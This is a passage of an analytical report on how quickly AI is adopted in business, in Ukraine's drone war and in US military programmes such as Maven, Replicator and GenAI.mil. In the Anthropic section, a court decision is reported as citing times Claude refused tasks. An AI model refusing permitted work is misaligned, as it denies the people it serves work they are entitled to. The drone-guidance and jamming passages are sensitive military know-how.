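Outside programming, most managers report little change so far. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, as Alexander's account of individual adoption would suggest, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

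Small firms show a similar gap. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 graduates of the bank's business program, who are probably more ambitious than most owners. Although 86 percent had adopted AI, only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations.

Large companies are deploying AI more widely without a matching rise in reported profits. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey reported that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit was 37 percent, close to the 39 percent in McKinsey's 2025 survey. But profit is a poor measure of effective use in a competitive market. If two insurers cut costs with AI and then cut their prices, their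 customers get the benefit and neither insurer's profit has to rise.

Competition has clearly shortened the time between building a model and releasing it, and the European experiment suggests it also encourages firms to spend on AI. There is much less evidence that it has sped up effective use. Even in programming, where the gains are largest, the company that doubled its output was responding to an executive's target, and its developers needed months of practice. A convincing test would compare the results of firms facing strong and weak competition over the same years, as Bloom and colleagues did in their study of Chinese imports and computers.

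## How fast drones and autonomy spread in the Russia–Ukraine war

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine has been under much stronger pressure than any company deciding whether to buy AI. It turned small piloted drones from a rarity into its main weapon in about three years. Autonomy has spread more slowly, although both armies had good reason to want it. In this war, autonomy mostly means software that steers a drone for the last part of its flight.

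### From thousands of drones to millions

The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft whose pilot wears goggles showing its camera's view. Many carry explosives and crash into their targets. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, reports that both armies began using them in late 2022. FPV drones cost $300 to $400 each, according to Just Security, and partly made up for Ukraine's shortage of artillery shells.

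Seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study based on 38 interviews. The later production figures in this table come from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*.

| Year | Drones made in Ukraine | Share of casualties attributed to drones |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 5,000 | under 10% |
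| 2023 | 800,000 | no figure |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | no figure |
| 2025 | at least 4 million | around 80% |
| 2026 | 7 million (planned) | about 70% (Russian losses in September) |

The first jump may be exaggerated, because the 2022 figure covers only seven companies. The casualty shares for 2022 and 2025 come from the French Institute of International Relations, as reported by Euromaidan Press. The apparent fall in 2026 doesn't show that drones became less important, because the 2026 share comes from a different source, Ukrainian military figures in the Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). Latvian intelligence put the share at 70 to 80 percent in January 2026, according to hirado.hu's *Ukrajnai háború* (2026).

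Ukrainian officials give even higher figures for drones' share of targets hit. Interfax-Ukraine's *Over 85% of targets on frontline hit by UAVs* (2025) attributes the figure in its title to a presidential adviser. Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, who had made drones a priority as defense minister, put the share at 95 percent in September 2026. These officials want money for drones and credit for the program. Counts based on video also probably favor drones, because drones film their own attacks and artillery shells don't. In UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Combat Drone Effectiveness Jumps From 4% to 33%* (2026), the army's commander, Oleksandr Syrskyi, credited drones with only about 60 percent of firepower and artillery with 40 percent.

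Ukraine's army also reorganized around the drones. Molloy reports that its brigades formed drone companies and that the army, which had no formal job of drone operator before, created new military specialties. A strike can require one team to scout, another to fly a drone that relays the radio signal, and other people to drive, set up antennas and prepare explosives. Infantry on both sides now often attack in groups of three to ten, because drones quickly find anything larger. These changes, most of which took less than three years, are evidence of absorption in a way that the purchase of a million drones is not.

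### Jamming and the answers to it

An ordinary FPV drone needs one radio link to carry the pilot's commands and another to send back video. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies, so the pilot loses control of the drone or loses the video. Both armies used jamming widely by 2023. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the American research institute CSIS, reports that manually piloted drones hit their targets only 10 to 20 percent of the time.

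Drone makers first responded to jamming by changing frequencies. In 2023 most drones used bands around 868 and 915 megahertz, according to Molloy, but by 2025 they used frequencies from 300 to 1,200 megahertz. A jammer built for the old bands was useless against many of the new drones, and neither army had enough equipment to cover the whole range. Makers also adopted digital links that hop between frequencies.

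Other drones unwound a thin fiber-optic cable behind them. The cable carried the pilot's commands and the video, so there was no radio signal to jam. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert, documented Russian fiber-optic drones on 7 March 2024, and Ukrainians copied them a week later. But one manufacturer told Molloy that his company had built a fiber-optic drone in 2022 and found the cable too expensive, at $1,000 for 500 meters. Ukrainian production of the cable grew only in 2024 and 2025. By September 2026, fiber-optic drones made up 70 percent of those the National Guard used, up from about a fifth (Vivdych 2026, *20% to 70%*).

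Fiber-optic drones have drawbacks too. The spool is heavy, so the drone can carry less explosive, and the cable can catch on trees. Soldiers have started shooting the drones down with shotguns.

Software can also help drones overcome jamming. The pilot flies toward a target and marks it on the screen. A small computer on the drone then tracks the target's image and steers toward it, even if the radio link fails. CSIS puts the usual distance for recognizing a target at about a kilometer. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use of this guidance on FPV drones to 2025, about two years after jamming became a serious problem. In 2026, this guidance reached longer-range drones that attack supply convoys.

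Engineers could copy or modify a drone in weeks, but equipping much of an army took years. Molloy reports that major changes to long-range drones take four to six weeks. Interceptors, which are drones that hunt other drones, took longer to become common. An instructor proposed them around 2023, when soldiers thought the idea impossible. A Ukrainian unit first used an FPV drone to destroy a fixed-wing drone in February 2024, and Ukraine made 100,000 interceptors in 2025.

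An army can also lose the advantage of a weapon it has already adopted. Western guided rockets hit their targets nearly 70 percent of the time in 2022, around 30 percent in 2023 and 2024, and often only about 8 percent in 2025. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, which credits these figures to the Ukrainian armed forces, attributes the decline partly to jamming. This is good evidence for the argument that an enemy makes automation harder by changing the task, though it also shows that engineers in a long war have time to respond.

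### Workshops, direct orders and points

Civilians did much of the early work. According to Euromaidan Press, hobbyists helped soldiers fly shop-bought drones, and volunteers taught soldiers to stream the video through Google Meet. By 2025 Ukraine had more than 500 drone companies. CFR's *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* cites two researchers who found that a product could go from prototype to the front within weeks because soldiers, start-ups, volunteers and officials worked closely together.

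The state remained the main buyer. In 2025 the Defense Procurement Agency supplied 2.4 million FPV drones, mostly through direct contracts with manufacturers, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (2025). Another 200,000 came through a digital marketplace that opened in July and let units choose their own equipment. Letting units choose probably improved the drones, but central spending paid for most of them.

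Brave1, a government program that supports defense start-ups, also invites foreign companies to test weapons in combat, where they get performance data and feedback from soldiers. Sullivan reports that the program's head advertised that companies needn't wait months for testing permits, and treats this as a clear case of shifting risk onto others. Ukrainian soldiers are in danger if a foreign company's drone fails, but they would also be in danger fighting without it, whereas a hospital patient who gets an untested AI diagnosis usually has a safer alternative.

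Ukraine also rewards units for confirmed hits with points that they can exchange for drones, jammers and other equipment. To earn points, a unit uploads video of a strike to Delta, the army's digital battle-management system, and Brave1 checks it. Manufacturers also learn from the data which products work. In the 2025 data, the most effective strike system was the Vampire, a heavy bomber drone.

The points system quickly gave Ukraine the kind of measure that Rosen thought armies at war lack at first, though not necessarily the right one. Successful drone strikes rose from 105,800 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June, according to defense ministry figures in Hodunova's *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (2026). Spending on drone contracts in the first half of 2026 was double that of a year earlier. But the ministry's monthly count of Russian soldiers killed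 or wounded by drones fell from 29,572 in January to 27,072 in June, according to *302,000 Russian troops have been killed or wounded by Defense Forces drones* (2026).

The extra strikes may still have been useful, because many targets are vehicles, depots or other drones, and Russian soldiers had become harder to find. But a commander who looked only at confirmed hits would think the drones had become twice as effective. Points may also draw units toward targets that are easy to film and away from less visible work such as laying mines.

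### How Russia caught up

Russia began flying FPV drones at about the same time as Ukraine but was slower to organize their use. It followed Ukraine in creating a separate drone force. According to Ukrainian intelligence figures in Forces News (2026), that force had 80,000 soldiers at the start of 2026, and Russia planned to expand it to 165,000 by the end of the year. A Russian center called Rubikon, set up in 2024, develops drone tactics and teaches them to the rest of the army. The Atlantic Council, an American research institute cited by hirado.hu, judged that the drone war had turned in Russia's favor from late 2024.

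Russian factories also greatly increased production. Syrskyi said Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026 (Kyiv Post, *Russia Plans 7.3 Million FPV Drones in 2026, Syrsky Warns*, 2026), and Ukraine's General Staff put the increase over 2025 at about 3 million (RBC-Ukraine, *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year*, 2026). In October 2026, a spokesman for Ukraine's National Guard counted more than 9,600 Russian drones in a day along the front, up from about 2,500 a year earlier (*Number of Russian drones on front lines has nearly quadrupled*). Ukraine has a reason to emphasize the threat when it asks allies for help, but there is little doubt that Russia is making and using more drones.

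Russia's survival wasn't at stake in the way Ukraine's was, so its adoption of drones suggests that an opponent's success with a weapon can be enough to make a country adopt it. Russia's adoption also fits the earlier model, in which two rivals both field a weapon and their advantages cancel out. Latvian intelligence concluded that drones make a strategic breakthrough by either side less likely. But a stalemate is much better than defeat for the country under attack, so Ukraine may have gained a great deal from drones even though Russia has them too.

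### How much the software does

CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for its early 2025 study. It found no weapon that routinely found, chose and attacked targets by itself. In 2024, Ukraine had begun buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the study, estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025). It is unclear whether the military met that goal.

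Stepanenko (2025) found in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that Russia and Ukraine were still racing to develop AI drones in June 2025. Axe writes that their use was widespread a year later. But in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard said that drones still had only "task-level autonomy", such as tracking a target or helping with navigation. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi without infantry, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones, but people steered all of them remotely.

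According to CSIS, software guidance raises drones' hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At a 15 percent hit rate, a unit needs nearly seven drones for each hit, which costs about $2,300 if each drone costs $350. At 75 percent it needs 1.3 drones, so a hit would cost about $930 even if the software doubled the price of each drone.

These hit rates come from interviews, many with people who make or buy the systems, not from a controlled trial. CSIS adds that Ukrainian forces expect guided drones to land within a reasonable distance of a target, not at an exact point on it. The software also needs new images as the enemy changes its camouflage. Still, if the benefit is even half as large as CSIS reports, lack of motive can't explain why so few drones had the software in 2024. Ukraine had to develop software that worked on small, cheap computers, then approve it and build it into drones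 from many manufacturers.

Operators stay involved because, besides steering, the job includes planning a route, finding the target and deciding whether to attack it. The software can match a vehicle to stored images, but not determine why the vehicle is there. One expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that errors can build up over a flight of 200 kilometers, after which a drone might endanger Ukrainian troops or civilians. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. Yet LSE IDEAS (2026) cites an estimate that up to 80 percent of a mission's success depends on the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability.

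### Why drones were easier to adopt than most technology

Small drones were unusually easy to adopt. They began as commercial products, and they helped artillery crews and infantry do jobs they already valued, so Horowitz's theory would also predict rapid adoption. Pilots see within minutes whether an attack worked. If a $400 drone crashes, there is nobody on board to be killed, and the crew launches another. By contrast, a navy can't risk losing several aircraft carriers while it learns to use them.

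Ukraine also relied on factories in China. CFR reports that nearly all Ukrainian drones used Chinese components in the first year of the war, though the share fell to around 38 percent by 2025. Molloy finds that Ukraine still depends almost entirely on China for some parts, including magnets and motors. This supports Ding and Dafoe's point that an army needs a large civilian industry behind it, although here much of that industry was in another country.

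Drones did not remove the need for other forces. In November 2025 Russian vehicles advanced on Pokrovsk under dense fog that hid them from Ukrainian drones. Justin Bronk of RUSI, a British defense institute, warns in Forces News' *Western militaries should not rely heavily on drones like Ukraine, Rusi says* that drones can't replace advanced weapons. Soldiers still have to occupy the ground, and Ukraine was short of infantry. Some soldiers have stayed in forward positions for 90 to 120 days, partly because enemy drones make it dangerous to replace them.

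Ukraine reorganized its command structure more slowly than it adopted drones. For the first three years of the full-scale war, its brigades often fought under temporary headquarters that had never trained with them. The army began grouping brigades into permanent corps only in 2025, after it had created a separate drone branch and begun buying drones by the million.

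## What slows military AI in the United States

The United States has far more money for weapons than Ukraine, but it usually takes much longer to get new ones to its troops. Its most expensive programs average more than 12 years from start to first usable delivery, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). Most of these programs are ships, aircraft, missiles and satellites, so the average is a poor guide to AI software, which can reach units much sooner. But AI normally has to go through the same steps, some of which are meant to catch faults before soldiers depend on a system.

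### From prototype to purchase

Suppose a company has a prototype that predicts which Army trucks will soon break down. Before buying it, the Army has to write a requirement, a formal statement of what it needs. Until 2025, major requirements also had to go through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, a review by senior officers from all the services that often took more than a year.

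The Army then needs money. It begins planning each budget about two years before it can spend the money, so officers who saw the need for the truck software in the autumn of 2025 would normally get funding no earlier than October 2027. Congress often passes the budget late, and the stopgap laws that fund the government in the meantime generally forbid new programs. Officials can move money from another program sooner, but large transfers need permission from Congress.

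Contracting also used to take months. In ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer says that simpler contracts and online marketplaces have cut the time it takes to choose a supplier to less than ten days.

Security officials have to authorize the software before it can run on a military network, and Stanley says this can take up to 18 months. By then the company may have released several better versions. The Army also has to test the software, and the time this takes varies widely. The Pentagon's guidebook sets out six phases for cybersecurity testing alone, ending with a simulated attack on a unit using the system.

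Finally, mechanics have to learn to use the software, and someone has to decide who will act on its warnings. *Is Replicator Replicable?*, a Harvard study by Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler (2025), notes that a new technology can require a service to change its doctrine, organization, training and facilities.

Projects often die between the prototype and the first regular purchase, a gap the industry calls the "valley of death". A research office may pay for the prototype, but one of the services has to buy the product from its own budget, and a small company may not survive a two-year wait for that purchase. Particle.news' *GAO Says Navy Must Reorganize RAS Investment to Meet Urgent Fleet Needs* reports that the Navy's autonomous systems have to compete for money with its major ship programs.

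Even a successful project can be slow. In August 2026 the Army ordered the first eight production models of TITAN, a ground station that uses AI to help find targets. According to Defense Daily's *Army Awards $192 Million To Palantir, Anduril*, prototyping took four years, and the companies have another 18 months to deliver.

### Project Maven

Project Maven, the drone-video project that Horowitz considered easy to adopt, began in April 2017 as a small Pentagon team. Troops in the Middle East were using its first software by that December. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor.

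The team's work led to the Maven Smart System, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes in detail. The system shows data from satellites, drones, radar and other sources on one map, marks possible targets, and suggests which aircraft or weapons could strike them. Stanley says people used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract to extend the Maven AI system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American military operations (Albon, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, 2024). By March 2026 every combatant command used it (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026).

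The number of Maven users rose from more than 20,000 in May 2025 to about 50,000 in January 2026. It had passed 100,000 by September, and a senior official credited the war with Iran for the latest increase, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). But the number grew about 2.5-fold in the eight months before January and only about twofold in the eight months after. The war may have made people use Maven more intensively, but it didn't make the number of users grow faster.

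Maven spread for almost nine years without being a program of record, one with a regular place in the Pentagon's budget. In a memo of 9 March 2026, obtained by DefenseScoop (2026), Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to give it that status by the end of September. He wrote that this would provide stable funding. The Pentagon then requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for the 2027 fiscal year.

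The evidence that Maven makes targeting faster is fairly strong. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in an Army corps used it to match the performance of a famously efficient targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Stanley says Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days.

These figures don't measure whether Maven picked the right targets. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, but its evidence is about speed and staffing. In 2024 Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg that soldiers correctly identified tanks 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven's software, which did much worse in snow. The software has probably improved since then.

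### What happened to Replicator

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced an initiative called Replicator. She wanted to counter China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people by fielding thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. She gave the job to the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial companies.

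Hicks's team avoided the two-year wait for a new budget by taking money from other programs, but it still needed permission from Congress. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reports that the Pentagon submitted its request in January 2024, about five months after the announcement. The Pentagon also sought $500 million for fiscal year 2025.

By its August 2025 deadline, Replicator had delivered hundreds of systems. The former head of its first phase said thousands more were on contract and still being built when he left that summer, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025). The exact number is classified, and some members of Congress complained of trouble getting information about the program. Ukraine was already building millions of drones, but most had a short range, and the United States would need many that could travel long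 distances in the Pacific.

Bureaucracy explains only part of the shortfall. The Washington Times (2025) reports that turf wars inside the Pentagon sometimes slowed Replicator. But Responsible Statecraft, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes systems that were unreliable, or too expensive or too slow to make in large numbers. Some were unfinished or existed only as concepts when officials chose them. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command many different drones at once. Replicator's managers avoided some of the usual delays but still missed their target, partly because the products weren't ready.

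In 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator to a new group under Special Operations Command, known as DAWG. By December the group was working on larger, longer-range attack drones, according to Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’* (2025). A second phase of Replicator, for defending against enemy drones, went to a separate task force. The first purchase under that phase was in January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026).

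Special Operations Command then began merging DAWG into yet another task force in October 2026, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*. This task force is supposed to help prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth hopes to establish by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that this will require legislation. Hegseth is also creating career paths for specialists in autonomous weapons, which Rosen would consider essential for lasting change.

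In October 2026 Hegseth asked for roughly $50 billion, far more than Replicator had, to build autonomous systems in huge numbers, according to Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026). Despite the Pentagon's sense of urgency, Congress still controls the budget, and it had not approved the money by the November elections, in which Democrats won both houses. Banner and Backbone's newsletter *This Week in Palantalk* cites an analyst who thinks the Pentagon's drone effort could receive a fraction of its request.

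### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

By August 2025 the Pentagon had abolished the joint requirements system. The military services now approve most of their own requirements, while senior officials focus on problems the services share.

Hegseth announced a wider overhaul in November 2025. Its strategy calls for managing related weapons together as a portfolio, instead of one program at a time, and for tailoring tests to each program's size and type. It also calls for finding ways to connect sensors, software and weapons within 24 months of a commander's request, using commercial products.

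Some contracting has become faster. The Army merged 75 Palantir contracts into one agreement and completed a competition for ammunition-management software in six weeks, according to Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon’s New Defense-Tech Order* (2026). But the Palantir agreement, worth up to $10 billion, doesn't commit the Army to buying anything, so it still has to fund each order.

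GAO found no sign that major weapons are arriving sooner. The 43 programs that had delivered a first usable version took 11 years on average, and 17 that had not yet done so expected to take more than 12. Those estimates are probably optimistic, because eight of the 32 programs GAO looked at closely had delayed tests or other intermediate steps without officially moving their delivery date by more than a year. However, the schedule data are mostly from 2025, too early to show the effects of the November overhaul.

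### Data, computers and trust

AI systems also need data, which abolishing a rule doesn't supply. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, says that before tools like Maven existed, analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. Maven has helped with targeting, but Stanley said in September 2026 that the Pentagon was still not good at connecting its supply records. The truck software could need those records to make sure a spare part arrived in time.

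The armed forces also need secure computers, because they can't train AI on classified data in an ordinary commercial data center. Pentagon officials have asked Congress to pay for government-owned centers. Replacing a model on a classified network is difficult too. Maven relied on Anthropic's Claude for its language features, and when the Pentagon fell out with the company in 2026, a senior official said he couldn't easily enable other models.

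The people who buy and manage weapons are also in short supply. Most of the programs GAO surveyed reported problems with their acquisition workforce, and most said they were not replacing staff who had left. Faster procedures may not help much if too few people know how to use them.

Operators have to learn how far to trust a system. If mechanics ignore the truck software's warnings, the Army has wasted its money. Too much trust can be worse. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile batteries operating largely automatically shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. Crews need practice in realistic conditions to learn when a system is likely to be wrong, and that takes time even when commanders are in a hurry.

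### Which delays protect people

Hegseth sees many of the Pentagon's rules as obstacles, and in October 2026 he asked officials "which rules can be signed away". The end of the joint requirements system suggests that a worried government can remove some delays quickly. Duplicate approvals and waits for the next budget do little to show whether a drone will hit the wrong person, so cutting them needn't make anyone less safe. But budget rules also exist so that elected representatives can refuse to pay for a weapon.

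Security authorization is partly a safety check. Some of the 18 months may be spent waiting for an official to open the file, and more staff could shorten that wait without reducing safety. But someone still has to look for weaknesses that would let an enemy read a unit's plans or alter its list of targets.

Realistic testing is the clearest case of a delay that protects people. Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 so that someone independent of a weapon's developers would oversee its testing. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office's staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He called some of its work redundant and expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

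The services run most of the tests, while the office reviews their plans and reports the results to Congress, so cutting the office's staff may save programs less time than it appears to. It also leaves fewer independent experts to object if a test is unrealistic. The Navy's torpedo shows what can happen when the organization responsible for a weapon also judges it. If the remaining staff missed a fault, soldiers and civilians would suffer most of the harm.

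Some checks, such as requiring mature technology at the start, can make a program faster. The Pentagon has a rapid path for developing and fielding weapons within five years. Of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technology, and many have struggled to produce anything troops can use. The F-15EX fighter started with mature technology and reached full production within five years. GAO has recommended that programs on this path either start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon has agreed.

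## Government and military AI under US–China rivalry, 2023 to 2026

In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that talk of a race between the United States and China was about building models. They added, "We have not seen a corresponding rush to adopt AI haphazardly." Since then, the Pentagon has offered AI chatbots to a workforce of three million and used AI to help choose targets in a war, and China has set goals for AI use across its economy.

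These events don't necessarily prove them wrong. They left military AI out of their analysis, and quick adoption is haphazard only if people skip checks they would otherwise have made. Rivalry with China must also be part of the reason. Each program can be graded by how far it has got. It is announced when officials have promised it, available when people can use it, used when many of them do so regularly, and effective when there is good evidence that it improves results.

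### The AI Acceleration Strategy

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed the AI Acceleration Strategy, a six-page memo from the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Defense Department. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He added that officials had to treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably an AI system does what the people in charge of it intend.

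In the earlier model of two rivals, this amounts to claiming that *a* × *G* is larger than *s* × *D* throughout the armed forces. Hegseth estimates neither product. He also applies the same rule to office software and to "kill chain execution", which means finding, choosing and attacking a target. His claim is easy to believe for office work, where a chatbot that drafts a bad travel policy does little damage, but it needs much more evidence where a mistake could kill the wrong people.

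Under the memo, new AI models should reach users within 30 days of their public release. Officials must report each month on how quickly seven "pace-setting" projects are deploying AI, and military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. Hegseth lists testing and security authorization among the possible "blockers", and created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not written into law. The department's main rule on autonomous weapons, which calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, is policy, not law, so in principle the board could waive parts of it.

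Hegseth also asks officials to rebuild their procedures as they would have designed them if today's AI had existed at the time. Factory owners had to make similar changes before they gained much from electric motors. But he can order a monthly report on deployment much more easily than a good redesign. The public text calls the competition an "AI arms race" but refers only to "adversaries" and never names China.

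### How much people use GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, one of the seven projects, is a website where the department's soldiers, civilians and contractors can use commercial AI models. It opened in December 2025, a few months after the Pentagon signed contracts with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. At first it offered only Google's Gemini. According to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, more than a million people used it in the first two months.

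By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had tried GenAI.mil. At the start of the second Trump administration, the department had about 80,000 users of generative AI. James Mazol, a senior research official, estimated that half a million people, about one in six of the workforce, used GenAI.mil nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). These counts should be treated with some caution. In the same week, another senior official claimed over 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), which is impossible if only 1.7 million people had ever used it.

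GenAI.mil took longer to add a second supplier than to attract its first million users. The department announced its partnership with OpenAI in February, but ChatGPT reached the platform only on 31 August, along with xAI's Grok. Both can handle sensitive but unclassified information, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. Hegseth's 30-day target applies to the latest models, so the delay may not have violated it, but the delay shows that the Pentagon was far from replacing models monthly.

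Officials describe large time savings. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said a report to Congress that used to take 200 staff hours could take five, according to Fortune (2026). In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, an Army captain says an AI agent cut one cybersecurity task from 100 hours to 15. His team built it in a tent with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, then had some of them help other units adopt it. Using soldiers this way is a sensible way to improve adoption, and the example is more informative than a count of user accounts. But both men were promoting the technology, and neither reported how long people spent correcting the results.

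Staff losses also give these offices a reason to use AI, apart from rivalry with China. The Pentagon had encouraged many employees to resign. Jacob Glassman, another research official, said in April that the department had lost "some really, really good people" and that this had created a crisis, DefenseScoop reported. He said staff had already built 100,000 AI agents.

GenAI.mil is clearly being used, but it is harder to judge whether it spread haphazardly. DefenseScoop reported soon after the launch that the Pentagon was telling people to use the tools every day but had not yet issued comprehensive guides or formal training. That is careless, but most of the work done with the tools is paperwork that somebody can check.

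### Safeguards on military projects

GAO looked at more dangerous uses in a report of 14 October 2026. It surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. A 2021 memo sets out six principles for such projects, among them testing and continuous monitoring. Six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements didn't match the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use.

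Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and most teams had at least begun to follow the principles. But the office that is supposed to help them had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganization. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April.

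Some of this neglect predates Hegseth's strategy. The council that coordinates the work stopped meeting in late 2024, before he took office, and resumed in August 2025. Still, if the Pentagon believed its own claim about speed, it would want people who could tell dangerous shortcuts from harmless ones. GAO argued that filling the posts would help the Pentagon adopt AI faster.

### Claude, the Pentagon and the war with Iran

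The strategy also required officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic, which had signed its contract in July 2025, sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 it refused to drop these two exceptions.

On 27 February the Pentagon labeled Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, a national security risk. Less than 24 hours later, the military reportedly used Claude when it began its operations against Iran, according to Sullivan. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera, says the military had reportedly also used Claude in January in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

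AI was therefore in use at the start of the war, and the Pentagon could not quickly stop using a supplier it had just condemned. It is less clear how much AI helped. The strikes that officials credit partly to Maven averaged about 340 a day, but measuring AI's effect would require knowing how many of those targets the military would have found without it. Public reports are also vague about Claude's contribution. Because the enemy was Iran, the war is better evidence about how armies behave when they are fighting than about the rivalry with China.

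In March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The designation, made under two laws, restricts other defense contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon work. Anthropic sued in two courts.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the two supply chain risk designations of Anthropic, finding that it violated the First Amendment because officials wanted to make a public example of the company. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found sufficient grounds for the Pentagon to treat Claude as a security risk.

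Part of the court's reasoning could apply to other AI companies. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with the government's version of Claude after delivering it. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also mentioned times Claude had refused tasks, although Anthropic had since fixed these problems. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens the range of conduct that can make a supplier a risk.

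On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing. On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He described the company's limits as a ban on managing battles and developing weapons, which is much broader than Anthropic's own description.

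The dispute supports the view that a government in a race will punish a cautious supplier. Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, and two of its competitors joined GenAI.mil while it was shut out. But Anthropic kept its terms, and on 19 November it went public, raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. A company with plenty of other customers can afford to refuse the Pentagon, but a start-up that depends on military contracts might fail before its appeal is heard.

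The Pentagon gave up Claude, which was already running in its classified systems, rather than accept two restrictions on its use. If it had cared only about speed, it could have kept Claude for everything the restrictions allowed and bought other models for the rest. In this case it seems to have valued control over its suppliers more than speed.

### Civilian agencies in the United States

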